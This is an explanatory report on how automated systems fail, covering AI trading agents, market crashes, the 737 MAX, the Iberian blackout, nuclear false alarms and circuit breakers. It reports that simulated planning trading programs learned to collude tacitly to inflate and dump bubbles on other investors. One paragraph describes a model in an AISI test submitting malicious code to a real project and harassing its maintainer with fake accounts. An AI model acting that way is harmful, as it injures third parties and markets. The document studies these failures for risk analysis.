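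A similar flaw in learning can cause something like a bank run. The European Central Bank (ECB) describes simulated Q-learning investors that had to choose between staying in an investment fund that might fail and leaving with a small, certain payment. Each failure they experienced made them more likely to leave, so they came to withdraw too often. Language models given the same problem handled its structure better, but their expectations of what others would do differed, so they did not all act alike and were harder to predict.

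In this research, the effect of greater capability depends on what improves. Dou and colleagues accept that more advanced algorithms could break up collusion that comes from poor learning. They doubt that anyone would adopt them, because rivals would adopt them too and everyone's profits would disappear. That seems to overestimate traders' restraint, since a firm that expects its rivals to upgrade has a strong reason to upgrade first.

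Giving the programs the ability to plan made things worse. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes speculating programs that anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. Some other investors in the simulated market bought whenever the price had risen. When the asset's value rose, the planning programs bought together, pushed the price above the new value, and sold to these investors before it fell back. This scheme is hard to sustain because each program can gain by selling first once a bubble has formed, but the programs learned to sustain it without communicating. Goldstein reports that the simpler programs didn't produce this pattern.

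The planning programs had some functional understanding and agency, at least within their small market, and used both to make prices less stable. This fits Russell's prediction better than Smith's. The programs' objective was profit, and it included no reward for keeping the market stable.

Goldstein thinks that such experiments carry over to real life better than experiments on people, because the programs don't know they are in a laboratory. That may be true of Q-learners, but a real market can still differ from the simulated one. In the 2025 study, all speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier. Dou and colleagues present that study as a proof of concept, not an estimate of how much collusion to expect.

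### Weaknesses in published trading agents

Many developers of trading agents start from a few published designs. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs and found that none described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None described both tracing a news item to its source and checking it against other sources before acting. Seven of the projects had released their code, and none of it enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. Knight Capital, by comparison, had set a position limit but never connected it to anything.

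Wang and Saxena then gave three language models a position in a stock and showed them a fake headline. All three models sold everything. The models also sold everything in response to real hoaxes, including a false press release in 2000 that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. Many people fell for the Emulex hoax too, so being fooled doesn't show that the models understand less than people do. The models differed from people in how they sold. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions.

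In a simulated market with 400 language-model trading agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Even without false news, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when Wang and Saxena added 400 agents whose model sold as prices fell. Automatic halts and fixed loss limits, which operate outside the language model and don't interpret headlines, prevented both effects.

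These are research designs, and a broker that runs a commercial agent may impose limits that the academic code lacks. The published results are also weak evidence of how well the agents would trade. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found 80 systems that researchers had tested by having them trade, usually in simulation. Only 47 of the 80 studies stated what the trades would cost. An agent that trades often can be profitable before fees and lose money after them.

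A model may also understand that an action is harmful and do it anyway. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately, but that in replays it attacked no less often when told the target was a real, unrelated person.

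### Whether AI would speed up a crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI could either stabilise the financial system or make it riskier, depending on how others respond. According to Kohli, their later work uses game theory to show how common data, speed and "strategic complementarities" (where an action becomes more attractive as more people take it) could make crises faster and more severe.

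A bank run is the classic example. Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1 each but can raise only $60 quickly. Everyone eventually gets paid if nobody rushes to withdraw, but if everyone does, the last 40 get nothing. A depositor who expects a run should therefore withdraw early, even if the bank would have been sound without one. An AI system that better predicts what others will do may withdraw sooner, and if rivals run similar systems on the same data, they will all withdraw at about the same time.

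The same ability could prevent a run. If all the systems recognise that the bank is sound and expect the others to do so too, none has a reason to withdraw. More capability brings either outcome sooner but doesn't determine which one occurs. If the systems decided within minutes, a response like the Federal Reserve's in 1987 would come far too late.

Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) therefore proposes measures including emergency lending that starts automatically and official AI systems that can communicate directly with those of financial firms. Automatic lending would replace some of the judgement that helped in 1987 with another rule, which could be triggered by mistake. The case for faster crises is still theoretical, since nobody has seen a crisis in which AI systems made most of the decisions.

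### How much control firms give to agents

Large financial firms use AI widely but rarely let it trade on its own. The latest survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026, found that 86% of firms had adopted AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*), compared with 75% in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

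According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, 80% of surveyed firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself. The percentages are rough because only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they described their own practices.

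Small investors may be moving faster. Wang and Saxena cite a figure of more than 150,000 trading-agent accounts at the American broker Robinhood by September 2026. The agents' effect on prices depends on how much money they control, which the number of accounts doesn't show.

Bank of England officials have become more openly worried about trading agents. In June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, warned that the agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion and a loss of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

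The committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, took up the subject later that month. It examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) emphasizes cyberattacks and operational failures more than trading. It cites recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, both individually and in interacting groups, and warns that firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and providers.

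That dependence already exists, even though autonomous trading is rare. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, and only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth (凤凰网). A faulty update from one supplier could make many firms miscalculate their risks at once. People would still approve every trade, but they would be relying on the same wrong numbers.

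## Automation outside finance: the Boeing 737 MAX, the Iberian blackout and nuclear false alarms

Trading crashes mostly moved money from some people to others, and exchanges could cancel some of the trades afterwards. Simple programs also tilt the tails of airliners, disconnect power plants and report incoming missiles, and their mistakes there can do lasting harm, including killing people.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

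The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward. These engines tend to push the nose up further when it is already pointing very high. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessors, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry into the first crash, MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was above a threshold. It then tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with switches that move the stabiliser electrically, but if the angle-of-attack reading was still too high five seconds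 after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. MCAS limited each command to 2.5 degrees but did not limit the total. If each command moved the tail 2.5 degrees and the pilots undid only 1.5, the tail would be four degrees out of position after four commands, even though none had exceeded the limit. Like MCAS, Knight Capital's Power Peg lacked a running total.

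Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, and Boeing did not test repeated false activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. On that basis, Boeing rated the failure "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had fitted the sensor the day before, and it had caused the same trouble on the previous flight. That crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. Their report left out much of what happened, so the airline did not find the fault.

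The crew of flight 610 knew none of this. A false stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that the aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

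In November, Boeing and the American aviation regulator, the FAA, warned pilots that a faulty sensor could make the nose drop repeatedly, and told them to respond by cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off. It soon read about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes what happened next. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the pilots cut the power as Boeing had advised. But the engines were still close to take-off thrust, and at that speed the air pressed so hard on the stabiliser that the pilots could not turn it by hand. They apparently restored the power so that they could use the motor, but this also restored MCAS, which pushed the nose down again.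 The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346.

Investigators disagree about how much of this to blame on the software. The Ethiopian bureau names the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The NTSB (2023), the American accident investigator, agrees that MCAS was part of the cause but says the bureau paid too little attention to the pilots' actions, because existing procedures would have let them recover. The Indonesian inquiry lists nine contributing factors, including maintenance and training, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). The NTSB may be right that the pilots could have recovered, but only one of the three crews that faced false MCAS commands landed, so relying on pilots to diagnose the problem in time was poor design.

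MCAS worked from little more than an angle and a threshold. A program with a model of flight might have rejected an angle of attack of 75 degrees, which is impossible for an airliner climbing normally. Subtracting one sensor's reading from the other would also have caught the error on both flights. This wouldn't have shown which sensor was wrong, but it didn't need to, because pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS. Boeing later redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

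The crashes complicate Carlsmith's expectation that people can simply switch off a program that isn't seeking power. Switching the program off worked on the flight before Lion Air 610. On the Ethiopian flight, it stopped the program but left the tail at the angle the program had set.

A malfunction on one MAX does not affect other aircraft, so the harm could not spread as it does in a market. But every MAX ran the same software. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. These would have happened one at a time, because each required a sensor on that aircraft to fail. A shared trigger, such as a faulty software update, could have affected hundreds of aircraft on the same day. Regulators stopped the harm by grounding the MAX worldwide for 20 months, but only after the second crash.

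### The Iberian blackout

Electricity grids have the links that aircraft lack. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire power supply in about half a minute. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to the panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), this was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

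Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines raise it. Most of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a solar farm absorbs 10 units for every 100 megawatts (MW) it produces. If it cuts its output from 500 MW to 300 MW, it absorbs 30 units instead of 50. The voltage rises, and because the proportion is fixed, the farm can't respond by absorbing more at that output.

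Each plant also had a relay that disconnected it if the voltage passed a set level, to prevent damage to the equipment. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so they could disconnect at voltages barely above the permitted maximum.

An example with invented numbers shows why this was dangerous. Suppose four plants disconnect at 436, 437, 438 and 439 kV, and each loss raises the voltage by 1.5 kV. When the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 437.5 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 439 kV, and the other two disconnect too. If each loss raised the voltage by only 0.5 kV, the voltage would stop at 436.5 kV and three plants would stay connected. Forced liquidation in crypto markets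 can cascade in the same way.

In the half-hour before the blackout, power had twice begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and switching more lines on, which also raised the voltage, though not beyond its limits. From 12:32 p.m. several large renewable plants reduced their output and small generators dropped out, about 500 MW or more in all. The rest took seconds:

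| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
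| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, stops |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

Some of the relays acted too early. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on its grid side was only 417.9 kV, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements. But correct settings would not have removed the conflict between protecting each plant and protecting the grid. A relay protects its own plant, and disconnecting is right for that plant even when it worsens the voltage for every other one. The market makers who withdrew in 2010 and 2014 faced the same conflict between protecting themselves and supporting the market.

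Spain had shunt reactors to absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The automatic defences acted in time, but engineers had designed them for a shortage of generation, when cutting off customers helps. Cutting off customers doesn't lower a voltage that is too high, and it can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines.

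The panel found no single cause, but its simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the simulations also show that more inertia, the spinning mass that resists sudden changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. Some people had blamed solar and wind power for providing too little inertia. The panel's main remedies are to make plants respond to the voltage, correct the relay settings and switch the reactors automatically, none of which would require a machine to understand the grid in any rich sense.

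Spain lost 25,638 MW of supply and Portugal 5,900 MW. More than 50 million people had no power, and trains, traffic lights and phone networks failed across much of the peninsula.

The death toll is much less certain. Officials reported eight deaths, four of them from fires or carbon monoxide after people turned to other sources of light and power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths from all causes with the number expected without a blackout. It found about 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and no clear increase in Portugal. An earlier Spanish estimate, in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), was 147, but its range included zero. Over the whole week, Spain had no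 clear excess. Some of the dead may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway, or the extra deaths may just be hard to detect among a week's ordinary ones. A toll in the low hundreds seems plausible to me, but the evidence is not strong.

Operators restored power to the first Spanish substation, near the French border, ten minutes after the collapse. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power plants failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's grid was fully working again by 12:22 a.m. In Spain, the main grid was live by 4 a.m., and 99.95% of demand was back by 7 a.m., according to the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

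The relays were partly responsible for this. Disconnecting the plants spread the blackout, but it also kept the voltage from wrecking them, so they could be switched back on. Large transformers can take months or years to replace. On the five-level scale, the blackout was a systemic crisis for most of a day, a level none of the trading crashes reached. A blackout lasting weeks would be a catastrophe, because it would cut off water, food supplies and hospital care for millions of people.

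### Three kinds of false alarm

A nuclear war would be worse still, and simple automation has several times given false warnings that one was starting. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Eight minutes later, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to declassified records at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and an emergency command aircraft took off (Kimball, 2019).

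The missiles were test data that a computer had sent out as if it were real. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and did not look like a local fault. Officers checked with the people running the satellites and radars, who had detected nothing.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to doubt. The Black Vault, a site that publishes government documents, reports that the screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. The warning computers regularly sent messages to test their connections, with zeros in the field for the number of missiles. A failing chip, which cost 46 cents according to Commonplace Facts (2015), began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the satellites and radars again showed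 nothing unusual. The fault produced another false alarm three days later.

(A famous story has an aide waking the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to report the attack. Sources don't even agree on the year. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* puts it in 1979 and Kimball in 1980.)

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board a few weeks earlier. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of missile engines. Petrov could not launch anything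 himself, and the Soviet leaders might well have waited for their ground radars, which would have detected no missiles. Scharre may therefore overstate the danger when he opens *Army of None* with the claim that the world almost ended that night.

In all three years, the warning systems were connected to screens and telephones and had no way of launching a missile. American officers compared evidence in a series of conference calls before anyone involved the president. According to National Security Archive documents, one of these calls took place in October 1979, after a radar in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a missile from a submarine. After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the system would probably produce misleading signals again. Time reports that Brown wrote there was "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable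 action on ambiguous computer data. Brown was defending a system he was responsible for, and the same records show that he considered the situation very serious.

Connecting the warning system directly to the missiles would have been reckless. If a warning system gives one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, then 1,000 of every 1,001 alarms are false, even if the system never misses an attack. A program that launched missiles at every alarm would probably start a war in its first year.

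Human understanding clearly helped in 1983, because Petrov had an idea of how an attack would begin and the report did not fit it. But in 1979 the display matched what experts expected, so their knowledge could only make it more believable. Evidence from other sensors ended that alarm, and a simple program can also require two separate systems to agree. This check works only if the systems' errors are independent. Several American command centres saw the same false attack in 1979 because they were receiving the same bad data.

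### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, fears that a "flash war" could break out the way prices collapsed in 2010. In Foreign Policy (2018), he points out that battlefields have no equivalent of the stock market's automatic trading halts.

Suppose two countries patrol a disputed coast with drones that may fire in self-defence. One drone turns sharply, and a drone on the other side classifies the turn as an attack and fires. The first country's drones fire back. Its missile batteries, which are programmed to respond to losses, then strike the enemy drones' base. Every program follows its rule, and the commanders hear about the first shot only after the missiles have landed. Like rival trading firms, neither country can test beforehand how its systems will interact with the other's.

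This can happen even if no government wants it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre argues that each side has to go faster to keep up with the other. Rodriguez's summary quotes Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions faster.

But speed matters much less in nuclear war than in trading. A trading firm that hesitates for a millisecond loses the trade, while a country with nuclear submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack. It gains little by launching within minutes, and launching by mistake would probably mean its own destruction. Leaders also have an interest in keeping the decision for themselves. States therefore have strong reasons to keep the process from warning to launch slow, and so far they have.

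Those reasons apply less well to a state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if its leaders died, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to order the launch. States may also be tempted to automate as a bargaining tactic. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, because an enemy who might hope for a human leader to back down can't expect that of a machine.

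A flash war between drones, air defences and other conventional weapons seems plausible to me, because slow reactions lose battles in conventional fighting. Automatic nuclear launch seems much less likely. But a conventional war that started in seconds could leave nuclear-armed leaders with a crisis they had no time to understand.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch now

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. These commitments are still mostly statements of principle, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries now need security agreements to turn them into practical safeguards.

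AI is entering the systems that inform the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and the United States is modernising its nuclear command network. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could improve how these systems process and verify information. That could help, because the operators in 1979 needed better checking. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that the safeguards for managing the consequences are not yet in place, and it calls for new safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

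A promise to keep a human in control doesn't determine what information that human will see. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could raise the risk of nuclear war by speeding up escalation, amplifying people's blind spots and flooding leaders with information. Their argument doesn't require a machine with motives. The worry is serious, but nobody can test it against anything like the second-by-second records of a trading crash.

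### Lethality, spread and reversibility

The three cases went wrong in different ways:

| Case | Deaths | How far the harm spread | How long it took to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 346 | To everyone on two aircraft, but not from one to the other | Never, for the dead; 20 months to return the fleet to service |
| Iberian blackout | 8 reported, possibly 100 to 200 more | To more than 50 million people in about half a minute | Less than a day for the power supply |
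| Nuclear false alarms | None | To bomber and missile crews on alert | Soon after people checked the warning |

A catastrophe needs all three to go badly at once. The harm from MCAS was lethal and irreversible but confined to the aircraft it was flying. The blackout reached two countries but was over by the next morning. The false alarms did no harm in the end, although a launch in response could have killed hundreds of millions of people and set off a counterattack that nobody could call back.

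These three affect each other, though, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. A blackout that destroys transformers takes longer to repair, and the longer it lasts, the more people die. Tight coupling also worsens more than one of them, because it spreads harm further and makes it harder to reverse.

In the nuclear case, where all three could be at their worst, people kept the machine from acting by itself, probably because the designers knew how much harm a mistake could do. That is reassuring about weapons that everybody already fears, but less so about systems like MCAS, whose makers rated its failure two grades below catastrophic. Boeing also relied on people to catch the error, but its pilots had only seconds to do it, several false warnings to sort through, and, on the first flight, no idea that the program existed. The officers who dealt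 with the 1979 false alarm had minutes and could check other sensors.

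## Circuit breakers and other limits on the damage

A stock exchange can stop all trading to give people time to think, an option pilots don't have in flight. Such halts are one reason trading crashes have stayed well short of catastrophe. Brokers also block some bad orders before they reach the market, exchanges cancel some trades afterwards, outside buyers step in, and central banks lend when nobody else will. But several of these safeguards have failed when people needed them, and a few have made things worse.

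### Halting the whole market

American exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, in response to the crash of October 1987. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges, shows how much trouble they have had choosing the trigger. At first, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, then about 12%. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but on 27 October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% set off the first halt. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the Dow reached the second trigger, which closed the market for the day.

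The SEC's staff found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers, so the exchanges raised the first trigger to 10%. In the crash of 2010, the Dow fell by about 9%, which was not enough to halt trading. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading that afternoon, because the first trigger no longer applied after 2:30 p.m.

The present rules date from 2012 and use the S&P 500 instead of the Dow:

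| Fall since the previous day's close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | All trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | The market closes for the rest of the day |

The current market-wide circuit breakers were first triggered in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 caused four halts in ten days. On 16 March, the S&P 500 had fallen more than 7% one second after the opening. The halts stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds without any serious fault. Futures trading took about a minute longer to stop, because the exchange in Chicago halted it by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

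The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. But it was judging its members' own rules, and nobody knows how those four days would have gone without the halts. Prices moved less violently from second to second after trading resumed, but on all four days the index later fell below the level that had triggered the halt. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the finance professor Hui Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning and thinks it would probably have coped without a pause. A pause can bring back buyers who left because they were confused, but it can't do much when prices are falling because of a pandemic.

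### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a market crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first day of trading under the new rule, the index had fallen by 5% at 1:12 p.m., which triggered a halt. After trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about seven minutes, on the heaviest volume of the day (Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016)). On Thursday the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the market closed for the day at 9:58. *China's Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes* (Cendrowski 2016) counts from the opening bell and includes the 15-minute first halt, so investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour. The regulator suspended the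 circuit breaker that evening. It admitted that the rule had amplified volatility, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

Many traders think a circuit breaker can pull prices towards the level that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose 100 funds each need to sell $1 million of shares by the end of the day, and would normally spread their sales over the last four hours. Together they would sell $25 million an hour, which would lower the index by 0.25% each hour. But suppose the index is already down 6%, and the market will close if the fall reaches 7%. A fund that waits may be unable to sell, so every fund sells immediately. Their $100 million of sales takes the fall to 7%, and the market closes. Without the rule, the index would have been down only 6.25% after the first hour, and buyers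 would have had the rest of the afternoon to respond.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the effect also works through buyers. Someone who buys just before a halt can't sell until it ends, whatever news arrives, so they will buy only at a lower price. The model predicts that volatility, trading volume and the chance of a sharp fall all rise as the market approaches the trigger. Chen and his co-authors found these patterns in E-mini trading records from 2013 to 2020. But the market gets close to the trigger only on very bad days, when it can be hard to separate fear of the halt from fear of whatever is driving prices down.

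The Chinese evidence is also mixed. Jian, Zhu and colleagues used second-by-second records of Chinese index futures in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. As the index fell towards a trigger, neither general volatility nor the chance of a further fall increased, but sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones. Traders sent more orders that used up bids, but the supply of bids did not grow. Being close to the same level had no such effect during a large index move in a period without the circuit breaker. This comparison favours the magnet effect, though it rests on only four days of trading under the rule.

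Evidence from March 2020 suggests the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the American halts. The Working Group also notes that the index fell by 6.07% on 11 March and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the next trigger, but two cases are weak evidence.

These findings may be compatible, because the Chinese and American rules gave traders different reasons to hurry. After the first halt in China, the index had to fall only two more percentage points for the market to close for the day. In the United States, the index had to fall six more points to trigger a second halt, which would last only another 15 minutes. The two triggers of October 1997 were also close together, and prices fell quickly from one to the other. China's 5% trigger was also very low for such a volatile market. BOFIT reports that this trigger would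 have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015.

The circuit breaker was probably not the only cause of the fall. A six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so investors had another reason to sell early.

Traders can rush to trade before a halt only if they know about it and can predict how it will affect them. The selling program of 2010 couldn't have joined such a rush, because it had no information about prices, let alone halts. A capable trading agent could, and would probably act faster than a person, so in this case more understanding makes the safeguard less reliable.

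### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

A market-wide halt doesn't help when one company's shares collapse on an ordinary day. Since the 2010 crash, American exchanges have also limited how far each share can move in a few minutes. For large companies, the limit is usually 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If that average is $25, nobody can trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, trading in the share stops for five minutes unless traders accept or withdraw that offer within 15 seconds.

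Prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times in 2025, but trading paused only 10,763 times (LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026)). In roughly nine cases out of ten, prices moved away from the edge within 15 seconds, which avoided a pause. The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Exchanges planned to start overnight trading in December 2026, and in May the committee was still preparing its proposal for bands during those hours.

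The bands had their hardest test on Monday 24 August 2015. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, was already down more than 5% before the market opened. Selling surged in the first minutes, according to a summary of the SEC staff's research note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. For exchange-traded funds, the number of shares on offer near the current price was more than 90% below normal. Trading was halted 1,278 times that day, including 1,058 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016).

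A market maker values a fund by adding up the prices of the shares the fund holds. Suppose half of those shares haven't started trading, and the market maker thinks they may have fallen by up to 20%. The fund could then be worth up to 10% less than its value at the latest prices, so a cautious market maker will bid about 10% less for it. That morning, many companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange started trading late. By 9:35, only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there had started trading.

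This can't be the full explanation. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also fell much further than the shares it holds, all of which opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts to a spike in trading volume and a withdrawal of bids and asks. The safeguards then slowed the recovery. NYSE Arca, the exchange where most of the affected funds traded, allowed only a small price change when a fund reopened. A fund that was further from the right price could not return to it at once, and the limits may have led to more halts (Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*). The SEC later approved common rules for reopening after a pause, as Markets Media reported.

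Meanwhile the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading when the official index falls by 7%, did not trigger. SPY had fallen by 7.8%, and the shares it held by about 8%, but the index was down only 5.2% because it still used Friday's prices for companies that hadn't opened on the New York exchange. The same flaw had misled arbitrageurs on the morning of 19 October 1987. A halt might have helped by giving the shares time to open before anyone had to price the funds.

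Prices had mostly recovered by midday, but by then some funds held by clients of Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, had been sold at a loss of about 30%. The instructions were to sell after a fall of 15%, but there were so few bids that some sales went through at much lower prices.

### Limits on orders, cancelled trades and outside buyers

Halts start only after prices have moved. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, applies earlier. It requires brokers connected to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. Knight Capital broke this rule in 2012. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists such controls among the main improvements to American share trading.

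A limit on orders doesn't depend on a correct index or on what other firms do, and traders can't avoid it by selling early. But it stops only orders that are faulty on their own. Investigators found no such order in the Treasury market in October 2014, so a limit on each firm would have had nothing to block.

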